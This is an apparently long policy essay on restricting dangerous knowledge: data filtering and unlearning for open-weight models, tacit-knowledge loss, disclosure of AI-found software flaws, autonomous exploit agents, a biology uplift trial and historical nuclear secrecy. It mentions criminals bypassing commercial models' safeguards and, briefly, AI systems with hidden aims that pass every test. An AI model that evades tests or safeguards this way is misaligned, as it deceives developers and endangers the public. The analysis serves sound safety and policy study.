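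The comparison is strong evidence that filtering and unlearning differ in substance, because it tested both against a deliberate attempt to reverse them. It is weaker evidence about frontier models. The largest model in the LLaMA leak, already three years old, had more than nine times as many weights as the models tested. A government could also do much more training than the researchers tried. Since a filtered model can still use material that a user supplies, filtering protects best against people who do not already have it.

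O'Brien and Casper returned to the method in their 2026 paper on open-weight models, written with a larger group. The group does not know whether bigger models need stricter filters. Bigger models can learn more from a few examples, so a document that slips through might teach them much more than it would teach a small model. A model may work out dangerous facts by combining harmless ones, which a filter that reads documents one at a time would not catch. Filters also make errors on multilingual text and on text that is harmful only in certain contexts.

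Hacking may be the hardest subject to filter. A text that explains how to find a flaw in a program helps both the person who repairs it and the person who exploits it, so thorough filtering would also make a model worse at defence. Casper and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. They also warn that a developer may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run, and would then have to repeat the run. The developer of a frontier model would be strongly tempted to release it anyway.

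*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to reduce the damage from filtering errors. It keeps the dangerous text in the training data but lets that text change only a reserved group of weights, which are deleted after training. In a small model trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to be forgotten, the method handled wrongly labelled documents better than filtering did. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many training steps as after one common unlearning method. A developer could in principle publish the reduced model and keep the complete one for approved users, but somebody could steal the complete weights.

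### Letting a skill die out

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that nuclear weapons would be partly uninvented if states stopped designing them for long enough and no new generation learned from the old one. A later programme would have the old documents but would still have to reinvent some of what the designers had known. Their argument challenges the common assumption that a technology cannot be uninvented.

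They based this partly on interviews with designers at American weapons laboratories. The designers used advanced computer programs, but these only approximated what happened in an explosion, so somebody had to judge when to trust them. New designers learned that judgement over years by working with experienced colleagues and comparing their predictions with test results. Much of it was never written down, and the designers could not have put some of it into words.

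MacKenzie and Spinardi also looked at how long other countries took to build their first bomb. If written information were enough, countries that had it should have finished much faster than the Americans, who needed about three years. The Soviet Union took four years after the war, even with detailed reports from spies. Several British scientists had worked on the American project, but Britain still took more than five years to test a bomb after deciding in 1947 to build one.

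All of these countries succeeded in building a bomb, and a lack of tacit knowledge explains only part of the delay. Britain and the Soviet Union also had to build an industry to produce the nuclear material, and neither had America's wartime wealth.

A later American case isolates the loss of skill better. In the 2000s the United States needed to make more of a classified material, code-named Fogbank, for an ageing warhead. It had closed the factory, most of the people who had worked there were gone, and the records were incomplete. When engineers repeated the old process, the product was faulty. They eventually discovered that the original had depended on an impurity, which the earlier workers had not known was important. The United States had invented the material, but it lost the ability to make it within about two decades and needed years to recover it.

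### How much AI know-how would survive

AI researchers also have tacit knowledge. When Meta trained OPT-175B, its copy of GPT-3, hardware failures alone forced the team to restart at least 35 times in about two months. When the loss suddenly rose, engineers had to decide whether the cause was bad data, a broken chip or a poor setting, and what to change before they tried again. EleutherAI had the published GPT-3 paper but failed to replicate the model, which fits MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument, although EleutherAI also lacked money and computing power.

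But AI developers write down much more of their experience. Meta published the OPT-175B team's logbook, so other engineers can read what went wrong and how the team responded. Training code also carries out the method it describes when somebody runs it. Researchers who inherit the code can start from something that works, even if they don't understand every choice in it.

They can also ask an AI system for help. If Claude wrote most of Claude Code, part of the skill needed to build such a program is now in Claude's weights, and anyone with a comparable open-weight model could use that skill decades later. The model would be a poor substitute for a colleague who had trained a frontier model, because people may never have written down the most important lessons. It could still shorten the apprenticeship that MacKenzie and Spinardi thought essential.

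Practice is also easier to regain. A weapons designer had to wait for a nuclear test, whereas a programmer can train a small model in an afternoon. Small experiments do not teach everything about large ones, so a long ban on frontier training might well cause people to lose the skill of running tens of thousands of chips together for months, but the loss would be slow. If 10,000 people had the skill, and 5 per cent of them left the field each year without being replaced, about 3,600 would remain after twenty years and 770 after fifty.

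A treaty that allowed ordinary AI work, as MIRI's draft does, would also keep many related skills in use. Finished models are a larger difficulty, because someone who keeps the weights can run the model without knowing how to train one. They can also copy it as often as they like, which nobody can do with a bomb. Uninventing AI would therefore require the models to disappear as well as the people who made them.

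Chip manufacturing looks more vulnerable to this kind of loss. The most advanced factories depend on thousands of specialists, on machines that few companies can build, and on adjustments that staff learn through long practice. If those factories closed for a generation, written plans would probably not be enough to reopen them. Few governments would want to close them, because they also supply chips for medicine, communications and almost everything else. But hardware controls have an advantage over attempts to erase ideas, because the know-how that is hardest to copy is how to make the machines.

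### Acting before, during and after a release

Before a release, a developer can still filter the training data, test the finished model, keep the weights private or decide not to train the model at all. Filtering has to happen before training. After that, the developer can only try to remove dangerous knowledge through unlearning, which may just hide it, or pay for another training run.

Whether a developer can withdraw a model after a limited release depends largely on whether the recipients get the weights or only the model's answers. Özcan and colleagues would let verified researchers download some dangerous models, which is close to what Meta did with LLaMA, whose weights leaked after a week. Tighter checks and fewer recipients could make a leak less likely, and a developer could make each recipient's copy slightly different to trace leaks. Tracing would discourage carelessness, but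 it would not recover the leaked weights.

Casper and colleagues recommend a trial period on the developer's own machines even for models that the developer intends to publish, as Z.ai arranged for GLM-5.3. During the trial, the developer can watch for unexpected uses, fix problems and change its plans before it gives up control of the model. The trial is useful only if it lasts long enough for outsiders to find problems and the developer is willing to cancel publication.

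After a public release, the developer has hours at most to withdraw the model before copies spread, and even that may not be enough time, as Microsoft discovered with WizardLM 2. It should still remove its own copy if the danger is serious, since some people will never look for another. It can then tell the companies and agencies most at risk exactly what the model can do, so they can start preparing defences before attackers learn to use it.

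## Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

A warning about what a dangerous model can do may reach attackers as well as defenders. It can help a power company close the weak points in its network, but it can also help a criminal find them. Publishing research poses the same problem, and Shevlane and Dafoe spend most of their 2020 paper on how to judge whether publication helps attackers or defenders more.

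AI researchers had been borrowing their ideas about publication from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release of GPT-2 an experiment in "responsible disclosure", security researchers' term for warning a software maker about a flaw before making it public. Richard Socher, Salesforce's chief scientist, also drew on computer security to defend releasing his team's language model immediately and in full. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that practices suited to software flaws would suit AI.

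### What each side gains

Publication makes little difference to attackers who already have the knowledge or would soon discover it. Attackers also share what they know, so one capable group can supply many others.

To use new knowledge from a publication, attackers have to notice it, understand it and supply whatever it leaves out, which may be just a computer or may be a laboratory and years of training. Knowledge meant for defence can also help attackers. Grover, a model that wrote fake news so that researchers could study it, came with a detector for its articles. Articles that had already slipped past the detector were harder for it to catch, unless it trained on many of them. An attacker with a copy of the detector could therefore use it to select the most convincing fakes.

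Defenders benefit only if the publication tells them something they did not know, such as the existence of one hidden flaw among thousands, rather than warning them about an obvious danger. Somebody must then find a defence, and there may not be a good one. In 2003, for example, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys.

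Even a good defence protects nobody until people adopt it. A website's owner can fix a flaw for every visitor at once, but someone replacing locks has to go to each building.

Shevlane and Dafoe attach no weights to these factors, so two people can agree on all of them and still disagree about whether to publish. They also set aside the wider benefits of open science. A result that helps attackers more than defenders may still be worth publishing for its value to medicine or industry.

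### The people in the middle

The "Goldilocks zone" is the group of people who can use a result but could not have discovered it. Its size depends on how hard the result is to discover and to use. If only a handful of scientists could make a discovery, the zone includes nearly every other expert. If the publication comes with a finished attack program, the zone also includes people with almost no training.

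Suppose 1,000 people want to attack a program. Ten could find a flaw themselves, another 90 could exploit it after reading a technical description, and the other 900 would need a ready-made tool. Publishing the description raises the number of capable attackers from 10 to 100, and publishing the tool raises it to 1,000. But if an AI model can write the tool from the description, publishing the description may have almost the same effect as publishing the tool.

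Shevlane and Dafoe discuss software flaws and pathogens. The last column of this table applies their questions to a general method for training more capable AI, which they do not treat separately.

| Question | Flaw in a program | Way to make a virus for which there is no vaccine | Better training method for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have it anyway? | Often, because flaws are plentiful | Some governments might, most others would not | Rival developers might, most criminals would not |
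| Can they use it? | Often, increasingly with help from AI | Only with laboratory skills and equipment | Only with many chips, unless someone else trains a model and releases it |
| Can defenders find a fix? | Usually, within weeks | Perhaps not for years | There is no single fix |
| Can the fix reach everyone? | Over the internet, though many users are slow | Slowly, even after someone develops a vaccine | Each defence has to spread separately |

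### Software flaws and early access to Mythos

A software maker can often remove a flaw completely within weeks by writing a small change called a patch, and many programs install patches automatically. Attackers may well find the flaw without help, since finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore think disclosure usually improves security if the maker has time to prepare a patch.

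The defenders who used Mythos Preview before its general release had an even better start, because they could look for flaws while the model and its findings were still private. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that a single Firefox release included fixes for 271 security bugs found with the model. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, meaning that normal use, such as visiting a web page, could trigger them. In April 2026 Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs found by all methods, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, and more than 100 people contributed code.

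An attacker could not necessarily have exploited each bug on its own. Firefox runs web pages in a restricted environment, so an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to take over the browser. Mozilla does not normally build attacks to test which bugs are usable, so the number that criminals could have exploited is unknown. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* reports Mozilla's view that an elite human researcher could have found all of the bugs. If so, some capable attackers might have found them too, which makes the repairs more valuable.

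Open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, have had more trouble keeping up. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic said that most of the usual 90-day repair period remained, but acknowledged that it was adding to the load on overworked people.

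The backlog of unpatched flaws remained in the autumn. According to Anthropic's public dashboard (2026), the company had disclosed 5,087 flaws of all severities in 680 projects by 2 November and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, about 12 per cent. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, found only 217 marked as fixed in Anthropic's more detailed ledger, about 4 per cent of those reported. Anthropic says some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it, so both counts may be too low.

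Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) compares Garrity's 217 fixes with 37,966 findings, which makes the result look much worse. But that total consists of what Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) calls candidates, meaning every crash or suspected flaw before anyone has checked it, so it may include many that are not real flaws and have nothing to patch.

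Criticism of the reports' quality is fairer. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had examined by early November, 19 were not security flaws and six were of low severity. In June, Schneier (2026) objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was asking people to trust its figures without releasing the details. Outsiders have since used the ledger to check some of those figures, and have found duplicates and withdrawn reports as well as real flaws.

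Early access clearly helped Mozilla, which had the staff to fix the flaws the model found. A long list of flaws may help a project with two or three volunteers much less. The flaws remain exploitable until someone fixes them, and another model may find them in the meantime.

### The time between a patch and an attack

Users are still exposed after a software maker has written a patch. Willis (2025), of Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for unknown flaws, describes two delays. Companies that build the software into their own products first have to pass the patch on, and users then have to install it. Anthropic's counts of patches do not account for either delay, so they do not show how many people the patches have protected.

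A patch also gives attackers information, because they can compare the old and new versions of a program and look for the flaw in the lines that changed. Suppose users install a patch after ten days on average, with the same chance of doing so each day. The share still exposed after t days is e^(−t/10). If attackers need 30 days to turn the patch into an attack, about 5 per cent of users are still exposed when the attack is ready. That share rises to 67 per cent if attackers need four days, and 90 per cent if they need one.

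In August 2026 attackers exploited two newly disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing printers. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* reports that a campaign hit hundreds of organisations four days after the disclosure, and that the attackers probably used AI to build and test their tools.

Google later found a server running a system it calls exploit_agent, which compares web applications before and after a patch, writes an attack and launches it without asking a person. Google considers this the first case it has seen of attackers automating the whole sequence. According to NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'*, Google did not say how many victims there were or establish that the system's attacks were the source of the stolen data on the server. The system also looked for flaws that software makers had already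 fixed, so prompt updates would have protected its targets.

Security researchers are keeping flaws secret for less time. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Project Zero will publish details 90 days after it reports a flaw, whether or not users have had time to install a patch. It will shorten this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. From January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, because other models are increasingly likely to find the same flaws as its own. A Hackaday column from a week earlier reports that other researchers independently found several of the flaws that AI tools had identified in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers.

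In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, secrecy is worth less when attackers would get the knowledge anyway. But a short deadline helps defenders only if they can meet it. Anthropic plans to publish its overdue reports after a further 30 days, so unless maintainers speed up, attackers will be able to read about many unrepaired flaws.

Large companies are already releasing fixes faster. Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 flaws in its November update, compared with about 100 a month in 2025, and Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) reports that Oracle changed from quarterly to monthly updates. But experts and American officials quoted by Reuters suspect that rushed patches contributed to recent failures at airlines and banks.

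Attackers use only a small part of what researchers publish. VulnCheck counted 100,000 published flaws by late November and knew of attacks using 1,363 of them. Defenders who cannot install every patch can start with the ones for those flaws. The count does not measure the damage from these attacks and leaves out any that nobody noticed.

### Attackers use open and closed models

The operator of exploit_agent had connected it to several models, including frontier models and local ones. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) also describes attackers using free programs such as ARTEX, which direct a model through the stages of a break-in. Security testers use such programs too, with permission. The FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August against targets including banks, hospitals, energy companies and government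 bodies.

Criminals can use closed models too. In February, Google described an underground service called Xanthorox, whose operators claimed to have their own model but actually used commercial ones whose safeguards they had bypassed. Other criminals break into companies' cloud accounts and resell access to the models there. In the worst cases, the thieves ran up bills of $1 million for their victims before being stopped.

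These reports cannot show which kind of model attackers use more. A company that sells access can see and report some of the misuse, but nobody monitors a model on a criminal's own computer. Google also sells closed models, so it sees misuse of those models best. Attackers have a reason to seek closed models while open ones remain several months behind at hacking, but no company can cut them off from an open model.

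In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, the computer scientist Craig Costello argues that governments still have an advantage in long, sophisticated operations, while AI makes it easier for ordinary criminals to get started. If he is right, AI is increasing the number of people who can use a published flaw.

### A virus without a vaccine

Biologists who discover how to make a virus more dangerous cannot count on a fix comparable to a software patch. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and that HIV still has no vaccine. In such cases, defenders learn from publication about a danger they cannot remove. Shevlane and Dafoe think the balance may favour publication if scientists could develop an effective treatment in a reasonable time.

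When there is no treatment, the main protection is that few people can use the information. Making a virus takes tacit knowledge, such as how to keep cells alive and free of contamination. An AI model might lower this barrier by answering questions and diagnosing mistakes.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory, where they worked without instruction on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus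 from its genetic sequence.

The researchers mainly measured whether people succeeded in all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus commonly used in research. In the group with AI models, 4 of 77 people (5.2 per cent) succeeded, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 per cent) in the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Participants with AI models did better at some parts of the work. About 69 per cent of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55 per cent of the others, although this difference also fell just short of statistical significance. They generally got further through the procedures, but the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because a hand movement is easier to copy from a video than from a description.

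### What the null result can show

The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists within eight weeks, since 73 of the 77 people who had access to them failed. It also shows how much published information can leave out, since 71 of the 76 people in the other group failed even with a laboratory and the whole internet apart from AI tools.

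The trial does not rule out an effect from the models. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. So few people in either group did that the result is compatible with AI having multiplied the success rate by anything from about 0.25 to 2.6. If the models had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. When the researchers combined the evidence from all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range still included no effect.

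The trial also provides little evidence about the people whom publication might help most. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, so they did not test trained biologists who could carry out a dangerous procedure but could not design it. A model might help these biologists more, because they would know what to ask and could recognise a wrong answer.

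In some ways the trial was easier than a real attack, because participants did not have to obtain the materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. But a real group could work for longer than eight weeks and practise using the models. It could also use the much more capable models of late 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

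The contrast with hacking exists partly because a system like exploit_agent can carry out an entire attack on a computer, while a novice in a laboratory still has to handle the cells. That difference would shrink if laboratories let AI systems control more of their equipment.

### A better training method has no single fix

If a laboratory published a method that halved the computing power needed to train a frontier model, most criminals would benefit only later, when another developer used the method and released a model. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore recommend judging a whole line of research by the methods likely to follow from it. For example, research on generating images later helped people put celebrities' faces into pornographic videos.

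Publishing the method does not give defenders a specific flaw to repair. A more capable model might be better at finding software flaws, planning biological experiments and imitating people. Software makers can patch the flaws, but biologists may need years to develop a vaccine, and companies may have to change how their staff verify a caller's identity.

Shevlane and Dafoe describe a case in which criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is too useful to abandon. Software might detect a fake voice, but a company would have to monitor its calls and put up with false alarms. There may also be harmful uses that people cannot foresee.

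A published method could also help defenders by making it cheaper for them to train models that find flaws. But Mozilla found its 271 bugs by using Mythos Preview, and did not need to know how Anthropic had trained it. A developer can therefore provide much of the defensive benefit by giving defenders access to the model, and can warn the public by publishing test results. This does not help defenders who are refused access, or those who want a system that nobody can withdraw.

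Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than disclosing software flaws does. They called their analysis preliminary, and they wrote it before models could find thousands of software flaws, when the main worries were fake text and fake voices. Their conclusion fits general training methods better than research on a particular defence. For instance, many developers could adopt a technique for filtering dangerous biology out of training data, but it would be of little use to most attackers.

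### Harm that nobody intends

The framework covers people who intend harm. In an appendix, Shevlane and Dafoe suggest it could also cover careless users, such as a laboratory with poor safety standards, or the graduate student whose supposedly harmless Morris worm spread much further than he expected. In such cases, the defence may be to fix the technology itself, before or after publication. In their example, the developers of a text generator that produces profanities could delay publication until they had solved the problem.

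This works less well for AI systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend. The people in the middle would be developers who can use a published method to train a powerful system but cannot tell whether it is safe. Publishing the training method would enlarge that group, while publishing reliable ways to test a system's aims might shrink it. Developers can see profanity in a model's output, so they know what to fix and can check whether they have fixed it. A system with a hidden aim might behave well in every test, and its developers could publish the method believing there was nothing to fix.

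## What earlier restrictions on research achieved

Physicists, cryptographers and biologists have all had to decide whether to withhold knowledge that others could use against them. Judging how well a restriction worked requires knowing what they withheld, from whom, for how long, and what other obstacles the excluded people faced. These other obstacles matter most, because secrecy can appear to have worked when the people excluded lacked uranium or a laboratory.

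| Case | What people withheld | From whom | For how long | Other obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission research, spring 1939 | Measurements of neutrons | Mainly Germany | About two weeks | Uranium, industry |
| Fission research, from 1940 | Most new American results | Germany, the Soviet Union | Until spies or other scientists supplied them | Uranium, industry, the war |
| Hydrogen bomb mechanism | The central idea | Other governments, the public | 3 years from the Soviet Union, 28 from the public | A working atomic bomb, rare materials |
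| Strong encryption | Software | Foreigners | Until 1991 for free software, 2000 for most products | Almost none |
| Gene splicing, 1974 | Experiments, not results | Nobody in particular | About seven months | Laboratory skill |
| Bird flu papers, 2011–12 | Methods and genetic details | Possible attackers | About five months | Laboratory skill and equipment |

### Szilard's campaign for silence

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard worried about nuclear weapons before anyone knew how to make one. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Szilard patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in the 1930s and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the form he then had in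 mind. They also suspected him of wanting money from the patent.

In January 1939 physicists learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. If each split released more than one new neutron, those neutrons could split more nuclei, and the process might sustain itself as a chain reaction. Szilard, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi of Columbia University to keep such work secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" He thought that a chain reaction was unlikely and that the cautious course was to play down the possibility.

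By mid-March both men had evidence that fission releases neutrons. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia, but Szilard then persuaded the group to ask the journal to hold them. His friends cabled Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris, the only other group Weart knows of that was doing a similar experiment. They suggested that physicists keep sending papers to journals, which would record who had been first but delay printing. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised support, and a group in Washington agreed to withhold its future papers.

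Joliot refused. He disliked secrecy in principle, and his team doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees. They also needed to be first so that they could raise money for nuclear power. And they thought the secret was already out, because they had seen an American news release that wrongly credited a Washington group with discovering the same neutrons. OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information, says the attempt at self-censorship largely collapsed at that point. A letter in the UC San Diego Library shows that Szilard obtained only a two-week delay for his own paper, from the 1 April issue of the *Physical Review* to the 15 April issue.

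On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Their paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. One of them warned the British government, and in Germany two groups independently wrote to government ministries. Weart thinks the plan came "within an inch of success".

That may be too generous, because at least one other person had the result without Szilard's friends knowing. Bostrom and colleagues recount that the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat made the same observation in 1939 and vowed to tell nobody. He changed his mind when war broke out because he feared a German bomb. A pact of four or five laboratories would probably have gained some months, but an outsider could have ended it at any time.

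### Censorship without a government

After September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing work on fission, but Americans continued to publish. When Szilard asked a government committee to do something about secrecy, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

In early 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard held back his own calculations for a nuclear reactor and persuaded a graduate student to withhold a thesis. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent him a paper that predicted a new element, later called plutonium, and argued that a reactor could make it and that it would undergo fission. Turner did not realise that he had described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication.

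On 15 June, however, the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two physicists in Berkeley who had observed the first step of the process Turner predicted but had not seen any connection with bombs. Protests came from as far away as Britain and helped to settle the argument over secrecy. Around the beginning of June, Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had already argued for censorship at a meeting of the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, and had become chairman of a subcommittee on uranium publications. On his own initiative he wrote to journal editors, who agreed to send him papers related to fission. His committee circulated the papers by post and decided which were harmless. The others were to be published later, with the original date. Within weeks, without any legal power to do so, Breit had stopped all sensitive American publication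 on fission.

The system worked because a few editors handled nearly every important paper, and because France was falling to the German army as Breit wrote his letters. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed any such scheme.

Even so, others soon discovered some of what Breit's committee kept secret. In July 1940, about two months after Turner wrote his paper, the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker reached much the same idea. Germany gained little from the idea because it never built a working reactor.

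### The carbon measurement

The most famous success claimed for this censorship concerns a measurement of how readily graphite absorbs neutrons. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they cause more fissions, but absorbs very few of them. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen and was extremely scarce.

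In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish, and Fermi lost his temper but gave way when a senior colleague took Szilard's side. In January 1941 Walther Bothe in Heidelberg measured a much higher absorption, and the Germans turned to heavy water, which they never managed to obtain in sufficient quantity. Weart wrote in 1976 that publishing Fermi's measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher 2025), a study of how American law could restrict AI research, quotes a later history that makes a similar claim.

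Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) dispute this in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. They recalculated the measurements from the wartime reports. Physicists express neutron absorption as an area, here in millibarns, and a larger area means a nucleus absorbs neutrons more readily.

| Quantity | Absorption, in millibarns |
|---|---|
| Pure carbon, modern value | 3.15 |
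| Pure carbon, Fermi and Anderson, 1940 | 3.0 |
| Pure carbon, Bothe, 1941 | 7.5 |
| Highest value at which a German physicist thought a reactor could work | 7.8 |
| Bothe's graphite, corrected | 7.7 |
| Graphite in the first American reactor, corrected | 4.1 |

Both sides used the same wrong figure for how carbon scatters neutrons. Park and colleagues consider this Bothe's most important avoidable mistake, since it raised his result for the graphite as a whole from about 7.7 millibarns to 9.2. They think Fermi came so close to the modern value for carbon because of errors in his experiment. An American repeat in 1942 gave 4.9 millibarns. Bothe also attributed to carbon some of the absorption caused by boron in the graphite. He had burned some graphite and tested the ash, but much of the boron had escaped with the smoke. Park and colleagues think it unfair to blame him for this, because scientists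 did not fully understand how boron escapes until the 1950s. Fermi had run the same test two weeks earlier and was just as puzzled by the result.

Bothe's practical conclusion was nevertheless sound. His graphite was the purest that German industry made in quantity, and it was barely good enough even in theory. The Americans made purer graphite with unusually clean petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, hotter furnaces and the highest priority in the war economy. Germany had lost its imports of American petroleum coke in January 1940 and was short of every kind of coke for making steel. When the German army reviewed the project in February 1942, its experts knew about the boron and still judged purer carbon practically impossible to produce.

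If Fermi had published, the Germans might have suspected impurities a year before the German physicist Wilhelm Hanle measured the boron in April 1941. They would still have needed better coke, though an earlier start might have helped them find some. The recalculation therefore cannot prove that secrecy made no difference, but it does suggest that the number was only a small part of the explanation. Secrecy also misled allies. According to Weart, the French physicists who fled to England were committed to heavy water, and the British followed them.

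### What the missing papers revealed

Soviet physicists had relied heavily on foreign journals. In February 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) proposed military work on atomic energy and cited recent research, most of it published abroad. Two Soviet scientists had used a paper by Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Britain, to calculate that a bomb would need 10 kilograms of uranium, far less than the tons that most physicists had assumed. In *David Holloway’s Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018), the leading Western historian of the Soviet bomb adds that Peierls had wondered whether to publish the paper.

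Georgii Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that American journals had stopped publishing new work on nuclear physics and correctly concluded that the United States had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. Breit's committee had hidden the contents of the research, but the absence of papers revealed its importance to regular readers of the journals.

According to a review of Holloway's history in the *New York Review of Books*, Flerov's letter might not have made a difference by itself. Moscow had other sources. A 1940 article in the *New York Times* alerted Soviet researchers to progress in the United States and Germany (Carnegie Corporation, 1995), and by October 1941 a spy in London had supplied a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible.

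Stalin's government did nothing with that report for almost a year. German troops were approaching Moscow, and Lavrentii Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected the information was a trap. Stalin ordered a modest research project in September 1942. He made it the state's highest priority only in August 1945, after the United States had shown at Hiroshima that the bomb worked.

### What spies could and could not supply

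Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. He also reported that plutonium emits stray neutrons, which rules out the simplest bomb design. Soviet scientists had no plutonium of their own to test. They exploded their copy of the American bomb in August 1949.

Holloway thinks the Soviet Union could have built the bomb without spies, though more slowly. It had aimed for 1947 and missed that target even though it had the design, partly because of trouble with its first production reactor. It also had to find uranium. In 1945 it didn't know where it would get enough, and by 1951 more than 300,000 of the roughly 600,000 people in the programme were mining or prospecting for it. A hundred tons of uranium oxide found in Germany reportedly saved a year on the first experimental reactor,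 about as much time as many secrets save.

Espionage does not seem to have given the Soviet Union the principle behind its hydrogen bomb. Fuchs passed on the Americans' early ideas, but they were wrong. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, reports that Soviet designers worked on them in vain until early 1954. The designers then found the principle that Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam had discovered in the United States in 1951. They suspected that the Americans had something similar because the explosions in American tests were so large.

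The hydrogen bomb's design was perhaps the most closely guarded scientific idea in the world, but the secret lasted only three years. The Soviet Union had first-rate physicists, an atomic bomb to build on, and proof that the problem had a solution.

### Secret from the moment of creation

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made nuclear secrecy a permanent part of United States law. It created a category called Restricted Data, which covers the design and manufacture of atomic weapons and the production of nuclear material. Unlike ordinary government information, which becomes secret when an official classifies it, Restricted Data is secret as soon as it exists, even if a private citizen works it out from published sources. Lawyers therefore call it "born secret".

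Mark and Scher consider the Act a ready precedent for classifying dangerous AI research. They point out that only nine states have nuclear weapons and that no terrorist group is known to have one. They admit that the Act's contribution may be indirect. The United States tried to stop several of the nine states from getting nuclear weapons, and any terrorist group would also need highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which governments guard and international inspectors count. Nobody has been able to separate the effect of the secrecy from that of the guards. Secrecy was also incomplete, since in August 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the wartime project that helped Soviet scientists choose between methods.

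### The *Progressive* case

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine in Wisconsin, tested the born-secret rule by trying to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist without a physics degree, had spent months working this out from unclassified publications, tours of weapons plants and interviews with scientists. He had no access to secret documents. The editors wanted to print the article because they thought secrecy kept nuclear policy in the hands of a security elite. According to Bostrom and colleagues, they judged that this concern outweighed the danger of helping countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa.

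A draft sent out for technical comment reached the Department of Energy. Officials declared parts of it Restricted Data and offered to rewrite them. The editors refused, the government sued, and in March 1979 Judge Robert Warren forbade publication. He accepted that the article was not a set of instructions for building a hydrogen bomb, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country get one sooner, and that if he wrongly ruled for the magazine, the mistake could be irreversible.

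The lawsuit made the secret harder to keep. To show which passages were dangerous, the government had to indicate which were accurate. Amateurs across the country began trying to work out the mechanism. In May an investigator found a detailed weapons report on the open shelves of the public library at Los Alamos, where it had been since officials declassified it by mistake.

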